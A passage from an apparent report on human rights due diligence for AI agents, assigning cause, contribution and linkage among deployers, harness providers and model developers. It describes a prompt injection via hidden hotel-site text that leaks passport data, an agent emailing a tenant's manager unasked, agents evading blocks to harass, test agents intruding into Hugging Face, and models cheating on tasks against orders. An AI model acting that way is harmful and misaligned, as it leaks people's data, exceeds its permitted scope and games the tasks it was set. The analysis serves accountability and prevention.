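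Its weakest point for a deployer is that consultation is optional. A firm could complete the risk analysis, decide that it knew enough and never speak to an applicant. The committee's supporting material, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025), covers risk analysis, not consultation. It warns that a screening system built on past hiring data may repeat past discrimination. It classes an employment agency that filters 10,000 applicants a year as "moderate" in scale and a health insurer's system that covers 1.2 million people as "large". The staffing firm, with 200,000 applicants, falls in between. The *Model* also suggests a limited pilot, so that the firm could find harms among a few thousand applicants before it exposes them all.

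The two methods combine easily. The firm could use HUDERIA's questions to examine the system and an HRIA's interviews to examine its effects.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2018 Facebook commissioned BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy, to assess the effect of its services in Myanmar. An estimated 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Some had used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya fled the army's violence in late 2017.

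BSR assessed Facebook's human rights impact in Myanmar from May to September 2018, interviewing 60 people there as well as Facebook employees. It concluded that before 2018 the company hadn't done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Alex Warofka, a product policy manager, accepted this on Facebook's behalf in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018). BSR recommended that Facebook adopt a separate human rights policy, enforce its content rules better, have more contact with local groups and preserve evidence.

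By November 2018, Facebook reported that it had hired 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages as reviewers and had begun to remove misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. It also reported that it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 and had found 63% of them itself, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017.

These figures don't show how much hate speech went undetected. They are also weak evidence that the assessment helped, because the share had already reached 52% in the second quarter, while BSR was still doing its interviews. Facebook seems to have changed mainly because of the same pressure that led it to commission BSR. The assessment is more likely to have contributed to Facebook's later cooperation with UN investigators. Facebook preserved data from 2018 and had begun to give them some of it by August 2020, although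 Rohingya refugees have had to pursue the company for compensation separately.

The harshest criticism is that the assessment came after the harm and then focused mostly on the future. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects that BSR gave only cursory treatment to past atrocities and Facebook's part in them. The article also notes that BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" impacts, whereas Principle 18 refers to identifying and assessing them, and infers that BSR's wording let Facebook avoid accounting for the harm already done.

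The inference from the wording looks weak, because BSR used the same phrase a year later in its work for Google, where there was no past harm to avoid discussing. The wider criticism is stronger. When people have used a company's product to incite atrocities, the company needs to know what to do next, but the victims need to know what happened and who was responsible. An HRIA that the company commissions to guide its future policy will rarely answer the victims' questions well.

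### Google's celebrity recognition tool

Google commissioned BSR much earlier, while developing a tool that would let media companies find celebrities in their footage, frame by frame. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) identified problems that an accuracy test wouldn't reveal. Celebrity has no agreed definition, so the database could include children or people who never sought fame. Some celebrities may have consented to the use of their image without understanding what they were agreeing to, and harassers could exploit labelled footage.

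Google planned changes to the product in response. It would:

- include only people whose main profession voluntarily puts them in the public eye
- remove celebrities who asked to leave the database
- sell only to approved customers in entertainment, media and sport
- restrict the tool to professionally filmed material

Google's *Respecting rights* credits the assessment with helping the company build a product in a sensitive area. All four changes concern who can use the tool, on whom and on what. These decisions become hard to reverse once customers have built the tool into their work.

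In its assessment, BSR didn't review data on the tool's performance, which Google examined separately, but it recognised that such tools may identify some racial groups less accurately. BSR also noted that Google could see little of what customers did with the tool, and urged those customers to carry out their own due diligence. The harness provider in the recruitment case could commission a similar assessment of its default settings before release.

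### Assessments of whole companies

GNI assessments and the risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act cover a company's systems more broadly, so they can show whether the company has a working process but provide less information about any one product.

GNI requires its member companies to be assessed regularly on how they apply its principles on free expression and privacy. Verizon, MTN, Wikimedia, Google, Meta and Zoom completed their assessments in 2025, and *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) summarises the findings. The assessments praised Zoom's handling of government requests but recommended a dedicated human rights function under senior direction. They advised MTN, an African telecoms group, to simplify its human rights playbook for non-expert regional staff, and found that Wikimedia needed written procedures for responding to governments consistently.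 It is too early to know whether these recommendations have worked, and the account comes from GNI itself.

A company can do well in assessments of its process while serious harm occurs in one country. Facebook was already a member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), with regular independent assessments, when it commissioned the Myanmar study. Similarly, a staffing firm could have an excellent policy and still use an agent that rejects people for missing a phone call.

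The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, every year and before launching features likely to affect those risks critically. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish reports, from which they may remove confidential information. The first reports appeared in late 2024. Under the Act's preamble, companies should involve affected groups and independent experts "where appropriate", the same qualification that the GDPR uses.

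According to Anjum, Google added the Act's requirements to a risk process it already had, and Wikimedia drew on its 2020 HRIA and a 2024 assessment of children's rights. GNI sees this as evidence that voluntary work prepares companies for the law. Earlier work does save effort, but an assessment from 2020 predates the chatbots that now answer questions people once took to Wikipedia. The staffing firm could safely reuse an old list of affected groups, as long as it made a new assessment of how the agent affects them.

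### Who pays, whom the team asks and what the company publishes

Facebook and Google each paid for the BSR assessment of their own product, and both answered concerns about independence by stating that BSR kept editorial control. That answer has some force, because BSR did criticise Facebook. But editorial control covers only the text, and the company still chooses the assessor, the budget and the subject. An assessor that hopes for more work also has a reason to be gentle. The staffing firm could reduce this problem by letting a trade union and an applicants' organisation approve the terms of reference and the choice of assessor.

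A team that interviews 60 of a company's 20 million users can still identify kinds of harm, since a few well-chosen people can describe a problem that affects thousands. But the interviews can't show how common the problem is or represent groups the team failed to reach, so the report should state whom the team tried and failed to interview.

Facebook published the Myanmar report in full, a decision BSR praised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*. Google published only a summary. Even that is more than usual, since most of BSR's technology assessments remain unpublished, according to BSR's *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade*. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* found that 38% of major technology companies publish ethical AI principles and that none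 disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments. The Myanmar report shows that "none" can't cover every past assessment, but disclosure is generally poor. Some secrecy protects interviewees or customers. Companies may also withhold findings for fear that claimants will quote them in court, but that secrecy protects only the company. Publishing the findings, the recommendations and the company's reply with names removed would protect interviewees and customers.

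### Consulting people who are scattered

If a firm releases a new version of its agent every month, an assessment as long as BSR's in Myanmar would span about five releases, so the firm can't commission one for each. It can still consult applicants and their representatives on what changes slowly, such as the agent's purpose, the facts the agent may count against an applicant, and the actions it may take alone. If they help set these limits, the firm can test each release against the limits and consult them again when it wants to change one.

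It is harder to consult 200,000 job applicants than a factory's neighbours because the applicants don't live in one place, and many don't know that an agent handled their application. According to Yang, Marlena Wisniak of ECNL warns that people harmed by agents may struggle to identify, document or contest the harm. The firm therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as consent.

A random survey won't reliably find the people an agent has wrongly rejected. If the agent wrongly rejects 1,000 of 200,000 applicants, a random sample of 100 has only about a 40% chance of including even one of them, and that person probably wouldn't know the rejection was wrong. Consultation is better suited to learning which circumstances the agent misreads than to counting its errors, which requires measurement.

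If a company can't consult affected people directly, the UN's commentary on Principle 18 suggests consulting credible independent experts, including human rights defenders and civil society groups. The OECD's AI guidance also provides for engagement at a higher level. For the staffing firm, this would mean talking to organisations that deal with many applicants. A charity that helps people with criminal records find work will have seen dozens of mistaken background checks, while most applicants will have seen one at most.

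Organisations have blind spots too. A union may represent permanent staff better than temps, and a national charity may know little about one town. Wisniak also stressed that efforts to reduce risk must centre on marginalised communities and people in the Global Majority (roughly, Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas), whom leading AI companies often overlook. Research ICT Africa reports a complaint from a UN panel in July 2026 that companies often finish due diligence before a product reaches African, Asian or Latin American markets. If the staffing firm expands into Kenya with a process that German applicants approved, it needs to consult applicants there.

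The firm could keep a paid panel of about 30 people, half of them recent applicants, and call in others for particular decisions.

| Decision | Whom to ask | What they may know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent should screen applications at all | Recent applicants, temps, unions, disability organisations | Whether people would want a human reader instead, and what would stop them asking for one |
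| Which facts may count against an applicant | Carers, shift workers, older applicants | Innocent reasons for gaps, short jobs and missed messages |
| Whether to order background checks | People with convictions, people wrongly matched to a record, charities that help them | How mistakes arise and how long corrections take |
| Whether to drop recruiters' approval | Recruiters, rejected applicants | Which errors recruiters catch now, and whether they have time to read |
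| Whether to enter a new country or language | Local job centres, unions and minority organisations | Local signs of origin, and laws that exist only on paper |

Recruiters belong in the table even though they work for the firm, because some may know that colleagues approve rejections without reading them. They should be able to say so without their managers in the room. Some of the people wrongly matched to a record never applied for anything. CSR.dk's *Applying the UNGPs to Technology* calls for more engagement with non-users like these, and says that assessing a whole sector often leads to better solutions than assessing a single company.

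A joint assessment by the harness provider's clients would suit this case. The same charity could then answer one set of questions about background checks instead of eight, and an improvement to the default settings would apply to about 1.7 million applications a year. Each client would still have to consult on its own instructions. The clients would also need legal advice about what competitors may tell each other.

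### Letting AI look for the risks

A company short of time might hand much of this work to AI. Software can search complaints, news and court records for signs of harm, and a chatbot could interview every rejected applicant in their own language for less than the cost of a few dozen interviews by people.

Galit Sarfaty argues in *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that technology firms help interpret what human rights due diligence means when they decide, through their software, what counts as a risk, how severe it is and which risks come first. In her view, this moves judgement into proprietary models and makes engagement with stakeholders less important. Her research covers supply chain software and includes case studies of the providers Sayari and Assent, and interviews with technology firms, consultants and human rights advocates.

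The objection is stronger for agents. If the staffing firm asks a model to list the risks of an agent built on that same model, both may miss the same thing. A tool designed to find forced labour among suppliers is also unlikely to have a category for interview offers that expire overnight. Dodd (2025) argues in *Why we need critical analysis and a human rights-centred approach* that AI tools should complement engagement with people, not replace it.

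The UN human rights office (OHCHR) accepts that digital tools can extend engagement to more people and make it more accessible, but warns that the tools may also harm people's rights. *Towards rights-compatible use of digital technologies in stakeholder engagement* (2025), an OHCHR paper for a consultation in December 2025, asks which tasks only humans should do and how a system should refer people to a human. An applicant who has just been rejected by a company's AI agent could feel they are being screened again if the company's chatbot then questions them. Some will say only what they think will help their next application.

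A sensible division of work would have AI translate, transcribe and sort, while people choose the questions, conduct the difficult interviews and decide how severe a harm is. The firm should also check the sorting. Suppose a tool sorts 10,000 comments from applicants and marks 9,000 as not serious. If a person reads a random 300 of those 9,000 and finds nothing serious, the firm can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of them are serious. That could still be 90 people, so the firm should also give applicants a way to reach a person without going through the tool.

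## Deciding who caused or contributed to a harm

Once the staffing firm has found a harm, it has to work out how it is involved. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that caused a harm has different responsibilities from one whose supplier caused it. The harness provider and the model developer face the same question, and each of the three companies would prefer the answer that gives it the least responsibility. The agent's logs will help but can't settle the question, because it is about what the companies did.

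### Cause, contribute and directly linked

A company causes an adverse impact if its own activities are enough to produce it, according to the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018), the general guidance on which the AI version is based. One of its examples is a company that discriminates in its own hiring. A company contributes if its activities produce the harm together with other companies' activities, or if they lead another company to do harm, make the harm easier or reward it. Activities include failures to act.

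A company is directly linked to a harm if it neither caused nor contributed to it, but the harm is connected to its operations, products or services through a business relationship. A manufacturer whose products contain cobalt that children mined is directly linked to the child labour, even if a smelter and a trader stand between it and the mine. A direct link therefore doesn't require a contract. John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, explained in a letter to the OECD that the harm must involve the company's operations, products or services, and not merely another company that it deals with (Ruggie 2017). If the staffing firm underpays its cleaners, the model developer isn't linked to that harm, even though the firm uses its model.

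Principles 19 and 22 of the United Nations text set out what follows from each kind of involvement.

| Involvement | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Caused | Stop or prevent the harm, and repair what has already happened |
| Contributed | Stop or prevent its own part, press others to deal with the rest, and help repair the harm |
| Directly linked | Press the company doing the harm to stop; it need not provide remedy itself |

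Companies have most to gain from disputing whether they contributed to a harm or were only linked to it, because a linked company has no duty to repair the harm. A company that successfully argues it contributed to a harm rather than caused it must still stop contributing and help with the repair.

A sensible reading of "enough to produce it" is that a company causes a harm when the harm didn't depend on another company's harmful conduct. A firm that rejects women with the help of a spreadsheet has caused discrimination, whoever made the spreadsheet. If the phrase meant that nobody else's product played a part, a company could never cause a harm using software it bought.

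The OECD's AI guidance uses a single company in its example of causing a harm. Company V causes harm to its subscribers' privacy because it develops and runs a generative model, trains it on their private data without properly informing them, and fails to stop private data from leaking through the model's outputs. With an agent, three companies might divide Company V's work, and the OECD has no example of that.

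### What makes a contribution substantial

Under the commentary to the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a contribution counts only if it is substantial, which excludes minor or trivial ones. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, reproduces the commentary. The OECD's 2018 guidance lists three factors to consider: how much the company's activity increased the risk of the harm, whether the company knew or should have known about the harm, and how much the company's other steps reduced the risk.

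Suppose a retailer gives a factory less time than it knows production takes and restricts subcontracting. Excessive overtime is then likely and foreseeable, and the retailer may be contributing to it if it does nothing to reduce the risk. Similarly, an investor on the board of a steel plant may contribute to pollution by voting against equipment that would clean the run-off. It would have been further from contributing if it had supported another way of treating the run-off. But having a business relationship alone, or creating general conditions in which harm is possible, isn't necessarily enough to count as contributing.

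The Guiding Principles do not explicitly require a contribution to be substantial, as the OECD's wording does. In a 2017 note on banks, written for the campaign group BankTrack, the UN human rights office OHCHR played down the difference. It reasoned that a contribution has to make the harm happen or make it more likely, so trivial effects would not count anyway. This seems right for most cases, but in borderline ones the OECD's wording lets a company admit some effect and still argue that it was not substantial.

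That argument is risky for a company with many customers. Suppose a harness setting wrongly rejects one applicant in 2,000. At the staffing firm, this affects 100 people a year, which might look minor beside the firm's other errors. Across the roughly 1.7 million applications the provider's software handles, it affects 850. The provider made one choice about that setting, so it should count all 850.

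However, the severity of a harm doesn't determine whether a company is involved in it. Ruggie made this point in his letter, objecting to a draft of the 2018 guidance that used "significant" to define contribution. He wrote that severity affects only what a company should do about the harm. The published text uses "substantial" instead.

### One product, two customers

The OECD's AI guidance illustrates contribution with a workplace surveillance product. Company X sells a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails, laptop programs and internal messages, and flags behaviour such as tiredness, aggression and frequent criticism of the company. Company A, which has reportedly paid fines for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent, buys the system for a warehouse. It uses the findings to help decide whom to dismiss for organising a union.

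Company X contributed to this harm because the system's intended use was likely to harm people, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made harm more likely.

Company X also gives a university access to the system for a study of worker productivity. The university then uses it to monitor its employees without their informed consent. The OECD finds that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the university's reported purpose was not likely to cause harm and the university was not foreseeably a high-risk customer.

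The two sales differ in both the purpose and the customer's record, so they leave open whether Company X would contribute to harm if an ordinary employer with a clean record bought the system to monitor its warehouse. It probably would, because the OECD bases its finding on the intended use and the missing safeguards, and adds the customer's record as a further reason.

The university example is rather generous to Company X. Both sales lacked the safeguards, and a university is also an employer. An automatic notice to everyone the system monitored would have helped both groups of workers. But Company X had been told that the system would be used for a harmless purpose, and it had no reason to doubt this. Its product is still linked to the harm, so as soon as Company X finds out, it should press the university to stop.

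Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that the OECD's trade union advisory committee welcomed the guidance but criticised its lack of concrete recommendations on specific risks, such as violations of labour rights. The criticism is also fair for agents. Many harness providers sell through an online form without asking for the customer's purpose or record, so they would lack the two facts that distinguish the warehouse from the university.

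### How a linked company becomes a contributor

In another OECD scenario, Company Y is developing a system to detect a form of skin cancer and buys labelled images from Company B. Company B's workers label thousands of images, some of them graphic, and many report harm to their mental health, but Company B offers them no support. Company Y is directly linked to this harm. If it keeps buying the images and takes no steps to reduce the risk, it may over time come to contribute to the harm.

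OHCHR describes a continuum between the two categories. Suppose a bank learns that a client is abusing people's rights. It could raise the matter with the client's board, persuade other banks to do the same, or make further finance conditional on the client correcting the abuse. If it takes no reasonable steps like these over time, it may eventually be facilitating the abuse through the same loan, because it keeps lending while knowing what its money supports.

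Neither body sets a deadline for acting. The deadline should be short for an agent. If an agent wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year at one client, a harness provider that takes six months to consider a credible warning allows about 500 more wrongful rejections at that client alone.

A company can't rely on not knowing about a harm, because the OECD and OHCHR both count what it should have known, and OHCHR treats poor due diligence as a sign of contribution. In 2017 a group of large banks argued that they would generally contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as employment practices. Ruggie (2017) rejected this in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*. In his example, a bank makes a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. If the bank lends without a thorough inquiry and strict conditions, it contributes to any harm that follows, even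 if the loan isn't for a particular prison. A model developer that says it supplies only a general-purpose model makes much the same argument as the banks.

If a company linked to a harm takes reasonable steps and the harm continues anyway, the company generally remains linked and does not become a contributor, because contribution depends on its conduct, not on the outcome.

### Four questions to ask in order

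Put in order, these factors give a company four questions to ask about any harm:

1. Whose act was it? Start from the person harmed and trace back the instruction, default setting, permission or false record that led to the harm.
2. What could each company have foreseen? The question is about the kind of harm, since nobody foresees the exact sequence of events.
3. Which safeguards were missing, and which company should have provided them?
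4. Who could have stopped it, either beforehand or after learning of it?

People tend to start with the last question, which usually leads them to name the largest company. OHCHR warns that a company's influence over another doesn't determine whether it is involved in a harm. A company with no influence can still be linked to the harm, and influence alone doesn't make a company a contributor. The fourth question is therefore about a company's own controls and what it did once it knew.

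A company that caused a harm is also not excused because it failed to foresee it. According to the commentary to Principle 22, even a company with the best policies may cause or contribute to a harm it has not foreseen, and it should still help remedy that harm. Once the first question shows that a company's own operations did the harm, the other three mainly establish who else was involved. Ruggie advised weighing the factors together as "part of a totality of circumstances", so a company shouldn't turn them into a score.

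### An agent harms someone in a way nobody asked for

A property company uses an agent to collect overdue rent by email, with instructions to be polite and persistent. Without being told to, the agent finds a tenant's workplace online and writes to the tenant's manager about the debt.

The argument that the property company caused the harm is simple. Collecting rent is its business, and the agent wrote in its name using an email tool the company had connected. If an employee had sent the message, nobody would look for another cause. The company could reply that its instructions were decent and that the harm also needed a strange output from someone else's model, so it only contributed.

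The harness provider contributed to the harm if its email tool accepts any address by default, though it could answer that the property company was free to restrict the tool. The developer could argue that it was only linked to the harm, because its model serves thousands of purposes and the harness controlled whether the email went out. That argument fails if the developer's own tests had shown its models contacting outsiders to finish a task and the developer had not warned its customers.

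It was easy to predict that a persistent agent with an unrestricted email tool would sooner or later write to the wrong person, even though none of the three companies could have predicted an email to this manager. The property company caused the harm, and the harness provider probably contributed to it. The developer is only linked to it, unless it knew of the tendency.

### Hidden text on a web page

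A travel agency's AI agent has access to customers' bookings and reads hotel websites. One site contains hidden text telling AI systems to send recent bookings to an outside address. The agent sends the passport details of a customer's travelling companion, who has never dealt with the agency.

Whoever planted the text caused the harm. The agency can argue that it is the victim of a crime, like a company that has been burgled, and isn't responsible for what the attacker did. But it cannot say that it is merely linked to the harm through the attacker, because linkage requires a business relationship and it has none with the attacker. It could be linked through the harness provider or the developer if either of them contributed to the harm. Otherwise, the agency either contributed to the harm itself or wasn't involved.

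The agency is better described as having contributed to the harm. Attacks of this kind are well known, and the OECD expects companies that build or operate AI systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The agency let one agent read private data, read pages that anyone could have written, and send messages to any address. The attack would have failed if the agent had lacked any one of these abilities. The harness provider also contributed if it sold this combination with no warning and no approval step for new addresses.

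The developer can train a model to ignore planted instructions, but some attacks will still succeed. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is over 99%. If the developer publishes its failure rate, customers can plan for these failures, and the developer is probably only linked to the harm. If it instead calls its model safe against such attacks, it encourages customers to leave out their own safeguards and so contributes to the harm.

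### A customer harasses someone with a general-purpose harness

A man uses a general-purpose agent harness to send threatening messages to his former partner. When she blocks an account, the agent opens another. The man caused the harm, and criminal law can deal with him. The Guiding Principles apply to the companies whose products he used.

B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use* explains that a technology company can cause or contribute to a harm that a third party uses its product to commit. The harness provider will prefer to compare itself with the university, on the grounds that it sold an ordinary tool to a customer with no known record, and that a tool that can send messages only creates general conditions in which harassment is possible.

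The case against the provider is that it can expect some victims, even though it can't say who they will be. If it has 50,000 customers and one in 10,000 is a harasser, it can expect about five victims. The harness also removes the effort that used to limit a harasser, because the agent can keep going while he sleeps.

A provider probably doesn't contribute to a harm just because it expects a few bad customers, or every email service would contribute to every threatening email. But a function that opens new accounts after someone has blocked the old one has few innocent uses, and a provider that offers it without limits contributes from the start. A provider that sets sensible limits is linked to the harm, but does not contribute to it, until the woman complains. If it then leaves the man's access open, it becomes a contributor, probably within days. The model developer is in a similar position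 if its own monitoring flags the threats and it does nothing.

### One agent passes a task to another company's agent

An insurer's AI agent asks an investigation company's AI agent to check a claim. The second agent contacts the claimant's relatives under a false name and collects details about the claimant's health. The investigation company caused this harm because its agent acted as part of its operations.

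The claimant would naturally say that the insurer also caused the harm, because the claimant dealt only with the insurer, which shouldn't escape responsibility by passing work on. The insurer would compare itself to Company Y, which bought a service and was linked to the harm inside its supplier's business. That comparison is sound if the insurer had checked the investigation company and limited what its own agent could ask for. If the insurer's instructions had demanded an answer by the evening by any means, the insurer would be closer to the retailer that set an impossible delivery time, and would have contributed to the harm.

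Agents add a possibility that the OECD's scenarios don't cover. The insurer's agent might have found the investigation company in an online directory only a second before sending it the claim, so that nobody at the insurer had heard of the company. The insurer would still be linked to the harm, since the OECD doesn't require a direct contract. It would also be more likely to have contributed, because it let its agent hand a person's claim to any company. A list of approved recipients would have prevented that. The insurer's harness provider contributed if its software doesn't offer such a list.

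### If no person chose the harm

The definition of contribution seems to require a person between the company and the harm, because a company facilitates, encourages or motivates something that someone else then decides to do. When the retailer sets an impossible delivery time, a factory manager decides to keep people late, but there may be no such person when an agent writes to a tenant's employer. Three companies have made choices that look reasonable, and the software has produced something that none of them chose. According to this objection, the categories either make the deployer responsible for everything or treat the harm as caused by nobody.

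We can judge whether a retailer contributed to harm in a supplier's factory without examining the factory manager's decision. OHCHR ties contribution to a company's actions and omissions, so the relevant questions are what conditions the retailer set, what it knew and what it left undone. The same questions apply to a company that deploys an agent. When an agent takes the factory manager's place, one fewer person shares the responsibility. Holding the deployer responsible for its agent is less drastic than it sounds, because companies already answer for their other machinery and the deployer's responsibility doesn't cancel anyone else's.

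The objection still has some force in the case of developers. Showing that a developer contributed means connecting a training choice to the kind of output that caused the harm, and the developer holds most of the evidence. If a rare output causes harm even though all three companies took reasonable care, usually only the deployer will have a duty to remedy it.

A 2026 dispute concerned the same point. AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and discussed it mainly as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

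Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's emphasis on misalignment. They see a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and leaves the rules weak. They also object to phrases that blame the agent, and think the panel neglected ordinary corporate liability.

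The panel's brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", but it also describes difficulties with liability, such as proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one company to pay.

The two accounts mostly address different questions. Misalignment may explain how an agent came to do something, while the involvement framework is for identifying which company's choices let it happen. Evidence of misalignment even strengthens the case against a company, since a developer that knows its agents sometimes exceed their limits can't claim that the next instance was unforeseeable. Tucker and colleagues go too far when they write that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". If developers can't fully predict what training will produce, someone has to change the model as well as improve the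 security around the agent.

Incident reports are more useful when they describe a company decision that someone can change. "The property company let its agent email any address" does this, while "The agent emailed the tenant's manager" leaves out every company.

### What a court has asked about a vendor

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of human resources software, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating.

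An important ruling for vendors came in July 2024, when federal judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone to whom an employer hands over part of its work. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software took part in deciding which applicants went forward. Lin contrasted this with tools such as spreadsheets and email, whose makers have no part in the decision.

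In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims, so Workday must also face allegations of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would expose the California company to the laws of every state and of countries around the world (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

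The June ruling, which Sellers (2026) treats as a warning to human resources departments in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, is at least as much a warning to harness providers. The test in the 2024 ruling is whether the employer handed over a hiring function, and a harness that screens and rejects applicants probably performs one.

The involvement framework covers more than legal agency. A provider whose software only shortens CVs before a recruiter reads them might not be a legal agent, yet it could still contribute to discrimination. The OECD also says that its categories aren't meant to override national rules on liability, so the harness provider could lose in court and still reasonably argue that it was only linked to the harm, or win in court and still have contributed to it. Model developers are further from the hiring decision, and Rossini (2026)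 argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that gaps in legal liability for agents are especially large for developers.

If Mobley's allegation is true, each of the 100 employers would have seen one rejected application, and only the vendor could have seen a pattern.

### The three companies in the recruitment case

The staffing firm already knows that its agent forwards 3,600 too few of the 40,000 older applicants. Suppose the firm finds two possible reasons. Its own instructions tell the agent to reject anyone without a vocational certificate. To save money, the provider's harness passes only the last ten years of a CV to the model by default. The firm reruns the 40,000 applications with each setting on and off.

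| Settings | Forwarded | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12,000 (30%) | 0 |
| Certificate rule only | 11,200 (28%) | 800 |
| Ten-year default only | 11,600 (29%) | 400 |
| Both | 8,400 (21%) | 3,600 |

The rule alone excludes 800 people, and the default alone excludes 400. The other 2,400 are excluded only because the two settings work together. Many older applicants earned their certificates more than ten years ago, so the harness removes the certificates and the agent then rejects the applicants for not having any.

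The staffing firm caused the discrimination. Hiring is part of the firm's own operations, its rule alone accounts for the 800, and it could have run this test before the agent rejected anyone. The firm might argue that it only contributed to the missing 2,400, but it would still have to change the rule and help repair the harm.

The harness provider contributed, because without its default, 2,800 of the 3,600 people would have got through. It sells the software for recruitment, so it should have foreseen that cutting off old entries would hurt people with long careers. It could point in its defence to a notice in its documentation about the ten-year limit. A clear warning would count in its favour, but a line in a list of settings would not count for much.

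The model developer is linked to the harm. With both settings off, the model forwards older applicants at the same rate as everyone else, so the gap doesn't come from the model. If the provider reported that the next version showed a gap even with both settings off, and the developer kept supplying that version for recruitment without investigating, the developer would be moving towards contributing to the harm.

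The three companies' positions depend on the harm.

| Harm | Staffing firm | Harness provider | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older applicants rejected | Caused | Contributed | Linked |
| Applicant rejected over a stranger's conviction | Caused the rejection | Linked, or contributed if it knew of repeated false matches and did nothing | Linked |
| Attacker publishes background checks stored by the provider | Contributed if it kept checks it no longer needed | Contributed if its security was poor | Not involved |
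| Workers who label the model's training data suffer harm | Linked | Linked | Linked, or contributed if its deadlines or inaction made the harm worse |

In the second row, the background-check company caused the false record and the resulting harm to the applicant's reputation. The staffing firm caused the rejection because it let the agent act on a weak match without asking the applicant. In the third row, the developer isn't even linked to the harm, because its model played no part in storing the files.

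The harness provider may well dispute the 2,800 figure. OHCHR says such disagreements should be settled through dialogue with the people affected or a legitimate grievance process. A company that denies contributing doesn't have to provide remedy unless a court or another binding process obliges it to. But it must cooperate in good faith while the question is open, which for the harness provider includes handing over the logs.

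## Preventing harm before and during use

The staffing firm can stop the discrimination it found by dropping its certificate rule and having the harness provider pass whole CVs to the model. A reviewer could only have caught the wrong rejections one by one, after the agent had proposed them. The firm should therefore decide whether to use an agent and how much to let it do before turning to reviewers and notices.

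Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has published some of the most detailed advice on these choices, both for companies that buy agents and for those that build them. It launched its framework in January 2026 and expanded it in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. OECD guidance covers many of the same topics, mainly for companies that build or operate AI systems.

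### Whether to use an agent, and for what

An agent can read 200,000 applications as they arrive and make sense of CVs that don't fit a form. Without it, the firm would need about six more full-time recruiters, and recruiters discriminate too. But IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) points out that some tasks suit fixed, rule-based software better. If a job requires a driving licence, the firm can put a yes-or-no question on the form, and anyone can read the rule and object to it. A bad rule makes the same mistake every time, so the mistake is easier to find.

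Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, sorted its own IT support requests by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%. By these criteria, the recruitment agent could confirm alone that an application has arrived, but a person would need to review a rejection, since nobody can reverse it once a client has filled the job. These questions are useful, but IMDA gives no error rates for Dayos, which also sells the platform.

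The firm could narrow the task further. At OCBC, a Singaporean bank, agents extract figures from customers' documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth, while people make every decision. A recruitment agent could list qualifications and dates for a recruiter to judge. This would give up much of the saving, and a summary can still mislead. If the harness had dropped everything older than ten years, the applicant would have seemed to the recruiter to have no certificate. Narrow tasks also tend to grow, because a manager who likes the summaries will soon ask for a score, and then a minimum score.

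### Which tools and data it gets

IMDA recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. It also prefers limits built into the software to instructions in a prompt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) provides evidence for this preference. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with and without orders not to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer. The strictest wording, which threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Hacking challenges are very different from CVs, but the result is a good reason to build the email tool so that it can send only to the address on the application.

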